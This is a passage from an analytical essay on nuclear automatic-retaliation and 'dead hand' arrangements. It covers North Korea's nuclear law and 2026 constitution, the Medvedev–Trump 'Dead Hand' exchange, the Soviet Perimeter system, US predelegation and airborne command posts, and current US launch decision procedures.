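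The trigger is also vague. "Placed in danger" is a much weaker condition than "destroyed", and the clause doesn't require Kim to be dead. A conventional missile strike on a communications bunker could arguably meet the condition even if he were safe elsewhere. No sensor measures danger, so either somebody has to judge whether the condition has been met or the secret operation plan defines it more precisely, for example as several hours without contact.

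### The 2026 constitution and the headlines about it

North Korea's parliament revised the constitution in March 2026. Michigan Public's *Kim vows to 'irreversibly' cement North Korea's nuclear status* (2026) reports that state media announced the revision without describing the changes. The South Korean government released a text in early May, and within days newspapers were reporting that North Korea now had a constitutional duty to retaliate if Kim was killed (e.g. The News International, *North Korea ‘will fire nuclear weapon’ if Kim is killed*, 2026). Sinkewicz (2026) repeated the claim from the British *Telegraph* in Fox News's *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike*.

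The article on nuclear command in North Korea's constitution does not mention automatic strikes or what should happen if Kim dies. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) prints the old and new versions side by side. The old Article 103 made the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, Kim's top state post, commander of all the armed forces. The new Article 89 keeps that provision, explicitly gives the chairman command of the nuclear forces, and adds that he "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the state nuclear command organization.

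The institute's translation says that Kim "may" delegate, but its commentary says that he "should", which would be closer to an instruction. Other readings of the text also support "may". 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026), a note from a website that specializes in North Korea, describes delegation as an option that Kim has in a crisis.

North Korea itself published the constitution on its Naenara web portal in November 2026, the first official publication since the March revision (Reddy, 2026, *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*). The South Korean press found it consistent with the version Seoul had obtained earlier, according to Cole (2026), in *North Korea drops new constitution*. Sputnik's *朝鲜首次公布新宪法，承认存在朝韩两个国家* (2026), a Russian state media report based on the Naenara text, also describes Article 89 as letting Kim delegate, so the May headlines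 were wrong about the constitution.

The mistake probably came from confusing the constitution with the nuclear policy law. The News International attributes the automatic strike to a "revised Article 3" of the law, but Article 3 of the 2022 law already contained an automatic clause in nearly the same words. Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* distinguishes the two documents in its body but conflates them in its headline. Some of the coverage traced the story to a briefing that South Korea's intelligence service gave to lawmakers. In Asia Business Daily's *NIS*, two lawmakers who attended describe the nuclear change as giving Kim authority over the weapons, which is different from requiring their launch after his death.

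North Korea did threaten automatic retaliation, but in an ordinary law from 2022. The revised constitution is newer, ranks above that law, and gives Kim a choice. The two can coexist because the constitution determines who may hold launch authority, while the law sets out what should happen in one emergency. Bulin argues that the constitution now gives the head of the nuclear command, a Kim appointee, a legal basis to decide on retaliation. If that is right, the revision moved North Korea toward predelegation and away from automatic retaliation.

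Analysts disagree about whether delegation is new. The Institute for the Study of War says the constitution is the first time North Korea has mentioned delegating nuclear command. 38 North thinks the constitution only publicizes wartime plans that have probably existed for years and that appeared in the 2022 law, among other places. The institute's reading fits the wording better, because the 2022 clause does not mention handing authority to anyone. But 38 North may well be right about the practice, since a government can easily have an unpublished plan for its leader's death.

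### A machine or a standing order?

In *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, a commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, the South Korean defense researcher Lee Sangkyu argues that the automatic retaliation clause in North Korea's law refers to a machine. He thinks that interpreting it as delegation or predelegation reads too much into it. He compares it to Russia's Perimeter system, which in his account launches a special missile that broadcasts a firing order to the surviving nuclear forces. Lee does not claim that North Korea has such a system, but he thinks it will probably try to build one in the long term if its technology allows.

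Lee also describes North Korea's early warning as weak, which makes it harder to accept that a machine would order the retaliation. A computer that relied on poor radar might miss an attack or respond to one that wasn't happening. A simpler system could launch only after detecting nuclear explosions or losing contact with headquarters, but a conventional strike might kill Kim without a nuclear explosion, and communications can fail for many reasons in a war.

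Another 38 North analysis, *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022), interprets "automatic" as an order that Kim prepares in advance. It followed soon after the same analysts' study of five ways North Korea could arrange for nuclear use if Kim could no longer give orders.

| Model | Who decides if Kim is dead or cut off | Main drawback for Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Nobody new; commanders carry out an order he prepared | The plan is rigid, and enemies have a strong incentive to target him |
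| Devolution | A successor named in advance | The successor could become a rival, or might choose not to retaliate |
| Delegation | Nobody, unless Kim has already ordered a launch; officers then settle the details | He could give the order too late, or lose control too early |
| Predelegation | Officers, under conditions he has set | Officers could launch by mistake, and his authority looks less absolute |
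| Hybrid | Officers in selected units, probably those with short-range weapons | The risks of delegation remain in those units |

The 2022 analysis places the law closest to the first row. Another provision requires a command organization appointed by Kim to assist him "in the whole course" from decision to execution, and the analysis takes this as a sign that people remain in the loop. It interprets "automatic" to mean that commanders would fire whatever weapons were available from set sites at set targets without stopping to reconsider, and that surviving leaders would not be meant to review the plan.

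This is a standing order, much like the Norwegian mobilization directive of 1949. If officers obeyed it, it would partly commit North Korea to retaliating. But it isn't automated retaliation as defined here, because people still have to decide that the condition has been met and then launch the weapons.

Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, expected even more human involvement. In The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N Korea nuclear law*, Panda said it was unlikely for now that North Korea would use a technical "fail deadly" system, which fires when control breaks down. He expected an organizational procedure in which, for instance, a senior party official's confirmation that Kim had died in the conflict would release the weapons.

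The later evidence also suggests that people, rather than a machine, would launch the retaliation. Kim would have less need for a constitutional power to delegate to a command organization if a machine could already launch without it. *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026) describes North Korean exercises that rehearse nuclear command and checking that launch orders are genuine. Such checks are most useful where crews are waiting for instructions, though a machine could also authenticate orders. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Kim told the 2026 party congress to develop AI for national defense, but does not connect this with launching nuclear weapons.

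None of these analysts cites a test, photograph or defector's testimony showing that an automatic retaliation system exists. North Korea is secretive enough that it could have one anyway. Based on what is public, though, a prepared order or delegated authority is enough to explain both texts.

### Medvedev, Trump and the "Dead Hand"

The Russian threat arose from a dispute over Ukraine. On 14 July 2025 Trump gave Moscow 50 days to agree to a peace deal or face severe tariffs, and on 28 July he cut the deadline to 10 or 12 days. Medvedev, Russia's president from 2008 to 2012 and now deputy chairman of its Security Council, responded on X that each new ultimatum was a step toward war between Russia and the United States.

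On 31 July Trump wrote that Russia and India could "take their dead economies down together" and warned Medvedev to watch his words. Medvedev replied on Telegram the same day that if a former president's words made Trump this nervous, Russia was doing everything right. He advised Trump to remember his favorite films about the walking dead and how dangerous the "Dead Hand" could be, which he said did not exist in nature.

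Trump announced on 1 August that he had ordered two nuclear submarines into "the appropriate regions", in case Medvedev's statements were more than words. He didn't say where they were going, or whether they carried nuclear missiles or were merely nuclear-powered. Two days later he told reporters they were in the region.

The Kremlin did not respond until Monday, 4 August, when Dmitry Peskov, Vladimir Putin's spokesman, played the matter down. He said that American submarines are on combat duty all the time and that Moscow did not see an escalation, and he urged everyone to be very careful with nuclear rhetoric. When reporters asked about Medvedev, he replied that officials in every country have differing views but that Putin's position is the one that counts.

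Medvedev's post is hard to treat as state policy. He does not command the nuclear forces, and he described no trigger, no change in readiness and no rule that Russia would follow. His ironic remark that the Dead Hand doesn't exist also gave him a way to deny having made a threat. A simpler explanation for his wording is that Trump had just called Russia's economy dead, and Medvedev was making a string of jokes about dead things. However, he holds a state office, Peskov did not repudiate him, and some Western diplomats think his outbursts reflect what senior people in Moscow say privately.

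A government can benefit from an outspoken subordinate whom it can disown, because adversaries worry a little while the leader remains uncommitted. This is nearly the opposite of a government tying its own hands. Peskov backed away from this threat in a few sentences.

Russia probably gained nothing from Medvedev's post. Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff met Putin in Moscow on 6 August, the deadline passed on 8 August without the new measures against Russia that Trump had threatened, and Trump received Putin in Alaska on 15 August. There is no public evidence that the post influenced the decision to meet. Witkoff had already visited Putin several times that year, and Trump had already moved his own deadline. The post's one visible result was the submarine announcement, which was not a concession, though it may have done Russia little harm because the United States keeps missile submarines at sea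 in any case.

Medvedev's threat also didn't fit the dispute. The Dead Hand is supposed to deter a strike that kills Russia's leaders, but Trump was threatening tariffs, and nobody in Washington was proposing such a strike. Even if the US government had fully believed in the system, it would have had no reason to change its trade policy.

### The two cases and the four signs

| Sign | North Korea | Russia, July 2025 |
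|---|---|---|
| A machine decides on retaliation | No public evidence; the texts fit a prepared order or delegation better | The post gives no evidence either way |
| The adversary is told | Yes, in a published law | Only as a joking allusion, which the Kremlin then played down |
| Recall is made hard | Partly; the law requires a strike once its condition is met, but Kim keeps full control while he can exercise it | No |
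| Being believed is the stated purpose | Not in the clause itself; outside analysts infer it | No |

North Korea clearly meets the sign about telling the adversary and may partly meet the one about recall. The evidence about its purpose is less direct. The Korea Economic Institute's *DPRK's Law on the Nuclear Forces Policy* presents the command provisions as meant to add "substance and credibility" to a more aggressive nuclear posture. Panda thought they were meant to tell the United States and South Korea that killing the leadership would not spare them retaliation. Both interpretations are plausible, but they come from outsiders, and Panda's is mainly about showing that North Korea could still respond.

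For Russia, the score applies only to Medvedev's post, not to Perimeter or its design. An official could joke about a working retaliatory system without the joke being part of a plan to make others believe in the system.

### Why a weaker state would announce such a rule

Kim has good reasons to fear decapitation. South Korea's "Kill Chain" plan calls for striking the North's missiles, and possibly its leaders, if a Northern attack looks imminent. A companion plan, Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation, targets the leadership after an attack. The Business Standard reports that Kim cited Kill Chain by name in his speech on the 2022 law. The journalist Bob Woodward has written that the first Trump administration privately updated plans for a decapitation strike in 2017.

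Events in early 2026 must have increased that fear. American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, and a strike on 28 February killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, along with about 40 senior military officials. Bulin suggests that North Korea changed its constitution in response. The timing fits, but the automatic clause was more than three years old by then, and in 38 North's view the new constitution combines several years of amendments. The attacks may have influenced the sentence on delegation without prompting the whole revision.

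An announcement can help a weak state even if few people believe it. In the earlier example, an attacker does not attack if it believes the chance of retaliation is above about 9%. Suppose Washington thinks North Korea would have a 50% chance of being able to fire after Kim's death, but, if able, only a 10% chance of firing without an order from him. Washington then puts the chance of retaliation at 5%, and the attack looks worthwhile. Now suppose North Korea announces its rule, and Washington gives it just a 20% chance of being real and obeyed. Washington's estimate of the chance that North Korea would fire if able rises to 28% (20%, plus a tenth of the remaining 80%), and its estimate of the chance of retaliation rises to 14%, which is enough to deter the attack.

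A state with missile submarines that an enemy cannot find gains much less from automating retaliation, because the enemy already believes the chance of retaliation is far above the level needed to deter an attack. Automation would bring diplomatic embarrassment and the risk of an accident for almost no extra deterrence.

Kim's domestic position gives him a further reason to prefer an automatic rule. A named successor might gather supporters, and officers with launch authority would have a power he has so far kept to himself. According to the 2022 analysis in 38 North, the high turnover among his senior commanders suggests that he doesn't trust them much. A prepared order lets him threaten retaliation after his death without naming an heir or relying on his generals' judgment. The same concerns may also explain why the constitution says only that he "may" delegate.

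According to the same analysis, the threat is probably not very credible, because the order might not get through in a war. If enemies expect that, they still have an incentive to target Kim, and he might fire early in a crisis for fear of losing the chance. In the arithmetic above, if North Korea's chance of being able to fire is 20% instead of 50%, the announcement raises enemies' estimate of the chance of retaliation to only 5.6%, which is still too low to deter them.

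At least some of the rule's intended audience seems to take it seriously. Lee wrote that the law attaches a risk of nuclear retaliation to any South Korean military response and inevitably limits what Seoul and Washington can do. Rob York of the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, thought it would seemingly deter them from a limited "bloody nose" strike. But Lee also wanted South Korea to strengthen its conventional forces in response, and those forces are a large part of what Kim fears.

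The vague trigger adds to the danger. APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* warns that the automatic clause greatly increases the risk of nuclear use through accident or miscommunication. For example, if South Korea bombed a radio station to slow an invasion, without intending to kill Kim, a North Korean officer who had lost contact with headquarters would have to guess whether the nuclear command was "in danger".

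## Cold War systems for retaliation without the leaders

The "Dead Hand" that Medvedev joked about is based on Perimeter, a backup system the Soviet Union built in the 1970s and 1980s to get a launch order to its missiles after an attack had killed its leaders or cut them off. Soviet designers also drew up a version that would have given the order with no human decision, but the high command probably rejected it. Moscow kept all of this secret until after the Cold War, so Perimeter could have done little to make Soviet threats more credible. The United States prepared for the same kind of attack by giving officers advance authority, keeping a command post in the air and putting radio transmitters on a few missiles.

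### How Perimeter worked

In peacetime, Soviet missiles were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The leadership first had to send a "preliminary command" (Podvig 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*), which connected the channels that would carry the order. The general secretary, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff (the top military body) would probably have agreed to send it in a conference call. The command did not launch anything, so they could send it after an alarm they did not fully trust.

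The preliminary command also authorized at least one reserve command post to order a launch later, under certain conditions. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993), a former American launch officer, describes this step based on interviews with Russians who designed and operated the system. They said the General Staff would send a "fail deadly" message to a radio bunker about 40 miles south of Moscow. The message would contain part of the codes that unlock the missiles, so the bunker could then work without headquarters.

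Once activated, the reserve post waited for sensors to register nuclear explosions on Soviet territory from the light, ground shock, radiation or air pressure, and for the communications equipment to confirm that the link to the supreme commander was dead. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, lists both conditions, along with the leader's advance permission. Requiring both meant that neither a broken cable nor one accidental explosion far from Moscow would satisfy the conditions on its own. As long as the post could still reach the leaders, the decision stayed with them.

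People in the bunker then had to act, though accounts differ on how much they decided. According to Blair, a small team only carried out "certain mechanical procedures". In *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a RAND report on accidental nuclear war, Barrett describes an operator making the final decision with little information beyond the sensor readings and the lost communications. Podvig writes that the degree of autonomy is unknown. In one of Barrett's scenarios, terrorists set off a nuclear weapon near Moscow during a crisis with the United States, and the explosion cuts the bunker's links to headquarters. An officer sees on the console that every condition has been met and has an hour to decide, without further information, whether to fire at the United States.

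If the order came from the bunker, a buried antenna would transmit it to command rockets as far as 600 miles away. These rockets would fly over the Soviet missile fields and broadcast the launch order and unlock codes by radio, for about 30 minutes according to Blair and 20 to 50 minutes according to the 2001 chapter. Missiles in their silos could then launch without their crews, who might already be dead.

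The Soviets rehearsed this sequence on 13 November 1984. The General Staff sent the activation message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow, which sent the launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to an SS-18, a large intercontinental missile, which flew to a test area in Kamchatka. The exercise is good evidence that the rockets worked, but it doesn't show who or what gave the launch order. There was no nuclear explosion to set off the sensors, and Blair doesn't describe what the station's crew did.

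### What "automatic" meant

Some of the disagreement about Perimeter comes from the word "automatic". Blair stressed that the system could bypass commanders in the field and that even missiles on trucks would fire by themselves. Podvig replied, in a comment under the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), that individual missiles could indeed launch without their local crews, but that this has little or nothing to do with a machine that decides to retaliate. When a missile launches without a crew, the last step is automated, but somebody has already given the order.

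Barrett's summary of the Dead Hand can mislead in a similar way. It accurately describes a system that allows a launch "without oversight or real-time commands from national leadership", but in Barrett's account an officer in the bunker still makes the final choice.

David Hoffman, an American journalist, made the name famous with his 2009 book, *The Dead Hand*. In *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, a web page about the book, Hoffman describes an automatic system that would launch all the Soviet missiles if the leaders were killed, but the book describes a system with duty officers in the bunker. Valery Yarynich, a retired Rocket Forces colonel who had worked on Perimeter and became the most important public source on it, also said the system had duty officers.

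The officers may have had little choice. Daily Kos (2009), a political blog, describes three or four of them in a buried concrete globe with a checklist: the switch is on, the lines to the leaders are dead, and there are signs of nuclear strikes. Officers trained to launch whenever all three conditions are met would behave much like a machine. But they could still refuse, wait, or notice something odd about the readings, and an enemy could not be certain that they wouldn't. Perimeter with its crew therefore falls narrowly outside the definition of automated retaliation.

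### Did the Soviets ever build a fully automatic version?

Soviet engineers did plan a version that needed no decision in the bunker. The 2001 chapter describes this original plan. The leader could activate Perimeter at the first signs of an attack, and if the system then received no order to stop within a set time, it would launch the command rockets by itself. This put a person "on the loop", the usual term for someone who can stop an automated system, because the leader could cancel the strike after a false alarm. If an attack killed the leader, the retaliation would go ahead.

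The chapter reports that the Soviets apparently never deployed Perimeter in this form. When they decided to put it into service, they considered the automatic mode dangerous because the countdown might prove impossible to stop. They treated this as a defect, whereas a government trying to tie its own hands would have seen some value in it.

The most direct testimony is in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a Pentagon-funded study based on interviews with Soviet officers and weapons designers. The witnesses contradict one another. The table also includes a 1985 Soviet document that Podvig published in 2006.

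| Witness | Position | Date | Did an automatic trigger exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin | General responsible for the Rocket Forces' control systems | 1992 | Yes, for activation only in a crisis |
| Vitalii Kataev | Official in the Communist Party's defense department | 1993 | Yes |
| Andrian Danilevich | General Staff adviser on doctrine | 1992 | No; the idea was too dangerous |
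| Viktor Surikov | Deputy director of a leading missile institute | 1993 | No; his team designed it, but the military rejected it |
| Oleg Belyakov | Head of the party's military industry department | 1985 | No; he complained that nobody had taken up the proposal |

General Korobushin told the American interviewers that the Dead Hand was in place "right now" and that nobody would need to push a button. When they asked whether an earthquake might set it off, he said it was normally switched off. Surikov claimed to have designed the trigger, with seismic, light and radiation sensors. The head of his institute and Oleg Baklanov, the party secretary for military industry, approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev then rejected it, apparently after becoming chief of the General Staff in September 1984, and the trigger "was never realized". Surikov said that Akhromeev had acted on Korobushin's advice.

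Surikov is more believable than Korobushin, because engineers do not often claim that their own project was cancelled when it actually went into service. Korobushin brought up the Dead Hand to show an American interviewer that a US strategy of early strikes on the Soviet leadership would have been futile. He may have been describing Perimeter loosely or trying to impress the other side. Korobushin and Kataev, the two witnesses who said yes, are also not fully independent, since Korobushin gave his interview in Kataev's office with Kataev taking part. Hines and colleagues tried to question people separately to keep them from influencing each other, but admitted that this was not always possible.

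Danilevich's testimony is harder to use. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, he first described command rockets that launched after seismic sensors registered a massive attack, which sounds automatic. The interviewer objected that somebody had to push a button in the American equivalent, and Danilevich agreed, but he did not make clear which country's system he meant. Later he was more definite, saying that a fully automatic system could cause an accidental nuclear war and that "this idea was rejected and it was not developed in practice". The transcript marks a word just before this quotation as unclear.

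Belyakov's document is the best evidence because he wrote it at the time, for other Soviet officials, and had no foreign audience to impress. He complained that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system", which the top command would activate in a crisis, had not received adequate attention. Perimeter had already relayed a launch order in the 1984 test, so he was evidently asking for something else. The head of that department could also hardly have been unaware of an automatic system in service. Podvig concludes that the idea lacked support among the leaders and that the Soviet command system never operated in this mode.

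The later accounts agree partly because they share sources. The 2001 chapter says there is almost no information about the Russian command system and relies mainly on an earlier book by Blair, with some articles by Yarynich. Podvig and Barrett both cite Yarynich's 2003 book. According to Barrett, Blair wrote in 1995 that the Soviets had only partly deployed the Dead Hand procedures, which is more cautious than the 1993 article.

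Accounts differ on basic facts. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, places the officers under the Ural Mountains and says the system was on duty in 1985, while Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, gives 1986, citing the Russian defense ministry's website. Ryabikhin, a former Soviet Air Force officer, also repeats an unconfirmed report that artificial intelligence software runs Perimeter, but warns that most of the published details are rumors. These problems cast little doubt on the command rockets, which nearly every account includes. The evidence against an automatic trigger is good but comes from a few people and one document.

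### Surviving decapitation and buying time

Soviet planners had good reason to worry that their launch orders would not get through. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had chaired the Rocket Forces' scientific committee, calculated that after a full-scale American attack the Soviet Union could launch only 2% of its missiles. The Rocket Forces' research institute put the figure at 10%. Poor cables were part of the problem, and a single military line connected Moscow with the Far East.

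American policy made the fear worse. In 1980 President Jimmy Carter signed a directive on nuclear targeting, and press reports suggested that it called for early strikes on the Soviet leadership. In 1983 the United States began to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Kataev said that they could only have been meant for the leaders in Moscow, because they could not reach most Soviet missiles. Blair dates the idea for Perimeter to the 1970s, so these events cannot explain how it began, but they help explain why the Soviets kept working on it.

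Another reason for Perimeter, according to participants and later analysts, was that it gave leaders time to check whether an attack was real. Soviet radars were on Soviet territory, so they detected incoming missiles late. Suppose a leader hears of an attack and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is real. If waiting would mean losing the ability to respond, the generals will press for an immediate launch, which nine times out of ten would start a nuclear war by mistake. With Perimeter activated, the leader can wait a few minutes to see whether anything explodes. The false alarm of September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles that did not exist, shows why such a delay could matter.

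Barrett therefore suggests that Perimeter's most important audience may have been Soviet generals. If they trusted it to retaliate, they would have less reason to demand a preemptive attack or a launch on warning. Surikov's interview indirectly supports this. He said the basic Soviet posture was preemption, because well-informed leaders did not believe that their missiles and communications could survive an attack and respond effectively. Podvig maintains instead that retaliation was the only mission of the Soviet strategic forces. On either view, communications that were more likely to survive an attack would have made it more attractive to wait before launching.

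The reassurance story is weaker because it makes the people who built a doomsday system look prudent, and most of them told it after the Cold War. But it does fit the design. Engineers who wanted to give leaders an alternative to firing at once would build a system with a preliminary command that launches nothing, followed by a wait for real explosions. Neither of the two purposes, reassurance and survival, depends on the Americans knowing about the system.

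### A secret until 1993

American intelligence tracked both missiles in the 1984 test, which according to Blair seemed an unremarkable exercise. Blair's article appeared on 8 October 1993, almost nine years after the test and nearly two years after the Soviet Union dissolved. Korobushin had told the Pentagon's contractors about the Dead Hand in December 1992, but the public could not read their study until Burr and Savranskaya published it in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009). Some American officials corroborated details for Blair, so parts of the government knew something about the system by 1993, but it is unclear how much they knew during the Cold War.

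Blair's claim surprised many people, and The Independent reported the next day that other specialists considered it unlikely, though by no means impossible. James Woolsey, who was director of the CIA when the article came out, heard about the system years later from the journalist Nicholas Thompson. He replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that", as quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. In 2011, the Russian military confirmed that Perimeter existed and was still on duty.

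Perimeter's secrecy is strong evidence against a credibility motive, because the system could not make Soviet threats more believable to Americans who had never heard of it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because announcing Perimeter would also have helped to prevent a decapitation strike, and the Soviets still kept it secret. They may have done so out of habit, or to protect the radio bunkers from attack. Podvig notes that Moscow never tried to explain even the basic principles of its nuclear command procedures to Washington, including the emphasis on waiting and retaliating, which might have been reassuring.

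The Soviets did try to make their threats believable in other ways. Danilevich said that officials from the defense minister down repeatedly threatened to answer even a single American nuclear weapon with full nuclear force. He explained that this was propaganda and that if one had been used, "we would have gathered together to discuss what to do". Asked whether Soviet leaders had wanted Americans to see retaliation as inevitable, he said yes and mentioned these threats, along with early warning, hardened silos and mobile missiles. He did not say that they had told the Americans about an automatic system.

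Belyakov's proposal was different because it called, in parentheses, for activation "with a notification to the adversary". The Soviets could then have kept the system secret in peacetime and revealed it in a crisis, which would partly solve the problem in *Dr. Strangelove*. But a first announcement during a crisis would have been hard to believe. The Americans would have had a few days at most to decide whether a machine they had never heard of was real, and they would have known that the Soviets had a strong incentive to make one up.

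### American officers, aircraft and rockets

Blair described the American arrangement as a doomsday machine with "less technical gadgetry but more distribution of launching authority". Military commanders had authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Perimeter's conditions were nearly the same. By Blair's account, this predelegation lasted from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s.

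Declassified documents trace the practice to President Dwight Eisenhower, who approved the principle in 1957. Instructions from 1959 allowed certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to get a decision from the president or a successor. The stated concern was that the president might be unable to respond in time, not that the Soviets might doubt his will. Eisenhower also wanted to keep the arrangement quiet and preferred that people go on believing only the president could give the order.

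In 1964, American politicians argued over whether to delegate nuclear authority to commanders, the debate in which Schelling saw an attempt to look bolder. Secret instructions of this kind were already in force, but the documents became public only from the 1990s onward. If Washington had meant predelegation to impress Moscow, the 1964 campaign would have been an obvious occasion to confirm it.

One version of the instructions came closer to tying hands. Until October 1968, it called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president had died or disappeared during an attack, even if the attack was conventional or accidental. A commander would still have had to give the order, so the plan resembled North Korea's standing order more than a machine. President Lyndon Johnson's advisers considered the plan dangerous, and he approved changes that allowed a limited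 response. Like the Soviets with their countdown, the Americans gave up some certainty of retaliation to reduce the risk of a disastrous mistake.

The airborne command post was much more visible. From 1961 to 1990 the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, always had an aircraft called Looking Glass in the air with a general on board. If an attack destroyed headquarters, the general could take over, and from 1967 the crew could launch Minuteman missiles by radio. The Air Force publicized the flights because an attacker who knows that a general is airborne has less reason to bomb headquarters. The flights helped make American retaliation believable by showing that the United States could still respond after such an attack, but a person in the aircraft would have made the decision.

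The Emergency Rocket Communications System, in service from the 1960s until 1991, was much like the last part of Perimeter. A few Minuteman missiles carried a radio transmitter in place of a warhead and could broadcast a recorded order to American forces. A person had to launch the missile, and the crews who received the order still had to carry it out. Danilevich remembered the American system's name and told his interviewer, "you had it earlier and we built the same type of system". The Soviet General Staff therefore knew about the American rockets. When the Americans watched a test of the Soviet ones, they apparently did not recognize what they were.

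Even a well-known backup could look like preparation for a surprise attack. The Americans kept a command post in the air so that they could retaliate after one. But when the interviewers asked Korobushin, a Soviet general, why the Soviets had feared an American attack in the early 1980s, he listed the flying command posts among the reasons, along with new missiles and multiple warheads. He believed that the posts used a recording of the president's voice to activate launch commands.

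### The Cold War systems and the four signs

| System | A machine decides on retaliation | The adversary is told | Recall is made hard | Being believed is the stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter as deployed | Probably not; officers gave the order, after which missiles could launch without crews | No | No, while the leaders could still communicate | No; survival and time to decide |
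| Automatic version, rejected | Yes, after activation | Belyakov proposed it, at the moment of activation | Not by design; the plan allowed a stop order, but it might have failed | Not explicitly |
| American predelegation | No | No | Partly, until 1968 | No; no time to reach the president |
| Looking Glass | No | Yes | No | Only belief in the ability to respond |
| Emergency Rocket Communications System | No | The Soviets knew of it | No | No; getting orders through |

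Belyakov's proposal comes closest to Kahn's doomsday machine because it combined an automatic decision with a warning to the enemy. In the sentence that Podvig published, Belyakov called it "extremely important from the military and political point of view" but didn't explain why. Podvig presumes that the warning would have discouraged a decapitating strike. On that reading, Belyakov mainly wanted the Americans to believe that the Soviet Union could still retaliate after its leaders were dead. He may also have been concerned about whether the officers in the bunker would be willing to retaliate, since an automatic trigger would have removed any hope that they might hesitate.

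## Nuclear command and forces today in the United States, Russia and China

There is no public evidence that the United States, Russia or China has a system that would order a nuclear strike without a human deciding at the time. Russia comes closest, because it apparently still keeps Perimeter on duty. All three countries use computers to detect an attack, and each can launch on warning or is working toward it, which may leave a leader only minutes to decide. Officials mostly justify these arrangements by citing the need to survive a first strike and to decide quickly.

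The systems differ in what happens if nobody gives an order. Under launch on warning, the missiles stay in their silos until somebody with authority tells the crews to fire, while under automated retaliation they launch without an order. Perimeter is in between, because once the leadership has activated it, the decision passes to officers in a bunker if no word comes from Moscow after a nuclear attack.

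### How the United States would decide

The first steps are the most automated. Infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust of a rising missile, and radars then track it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper for members of Congress, cites an estimate that American nuclear command and control consists of about 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. One combines the sensor data to assess whether an attack is under way. It uses two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, so a fault in one kind of sensor should not be enough to convince anyone of an attack.

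In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) calls the existing technology for detecting and tracking launches semi-automated. People still judge what it reports. In November 1979, training data got into the warning computers and made them show a large Soviet attack. Officers dismissed the warning after checking the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing.

If a warning looks serious, the president joins an emergency conference with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military leaders, who describe the attack and explain the options. According to a separate Congressional Research Service paper on launch authority, the president then chooses from prepared war plans or, if there is time, asks for an alternative. An aide reportedly carries the plans in a satchel known as the "football". The president then proves their identity with codes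 from a card and sends the order to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces.

Neither Congress nor the military can overrule the president. Officers may question an order that looks illegal, but according to the paper, this would lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. The decision therefore depends unusually heavily on one person. An adversary who doubts that the president would retaliate has no other decision-maker to worry about, at least while the president is alive and in contact.

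A missile from Russia could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the American coast in perhaps half that time. To launch before the attack damages its missiles or command system, the United States would have to complete every step from detection to launch within that time. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to review the information and decide. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said the system is "designed for speed and decisiveness", not for debating the decision.

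### Launch under attack

The Pentagon calls launching in that interval "launch under attack," and the president can decline to do it. American submarines at sea would probably survive a first strike, and bombers could leave their bases during a crisis, so the United States could still retaliate hours or days later.

Critics want to give up the option to launch promptly because a false alarm could start a nuclear war. Without it, a president would have to wait for better information. Defenders reply that the president can already wait, and that no president is likely to mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out Russian attack. They also argue that being able either to launch promptly or to wait makes it harder for an attacker to plan.

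The disagreement is partly about how people behave under pressure. A president who hears that 400 missiles will be lost in nine minutes may not feel free to wait, even with submarines at sea. But the pressure acts on the president's judgment. If the president hesitates too long, the missiles are destroyed in their silos rather than launched automatically.

In late 2025, Vice Admiral Richard Correll, the president's nominee to lead Strategic Command, defended keeping the land-based missiles on alert. In his written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, he called these missiles the most responsive part of the force and argued that they deter any attempt to destroy American nuclear forces short of a full-scale attack on the country. The silos are spread over several states, so an attacker would need hundreds of warheads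 to destroy them and could not present the attack as a limited strike.

That argument concerns the ability to retaliate, and Correll used similar reasoning for the whole force, saying that no adversary should ever believe an attack could eliminate the American ability to respond. He answered "Yes" when asked whether the president should be the sole authority for authorizing and ending nuclear use. He also wanted to keep "calculated ambiguity" about when the United States would use nuclear weapons first. That ambiguity fits badly with announcing an automatic trigger, although a government could in principle be vague about first use and precise about retaliation.

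### What the United States is buying

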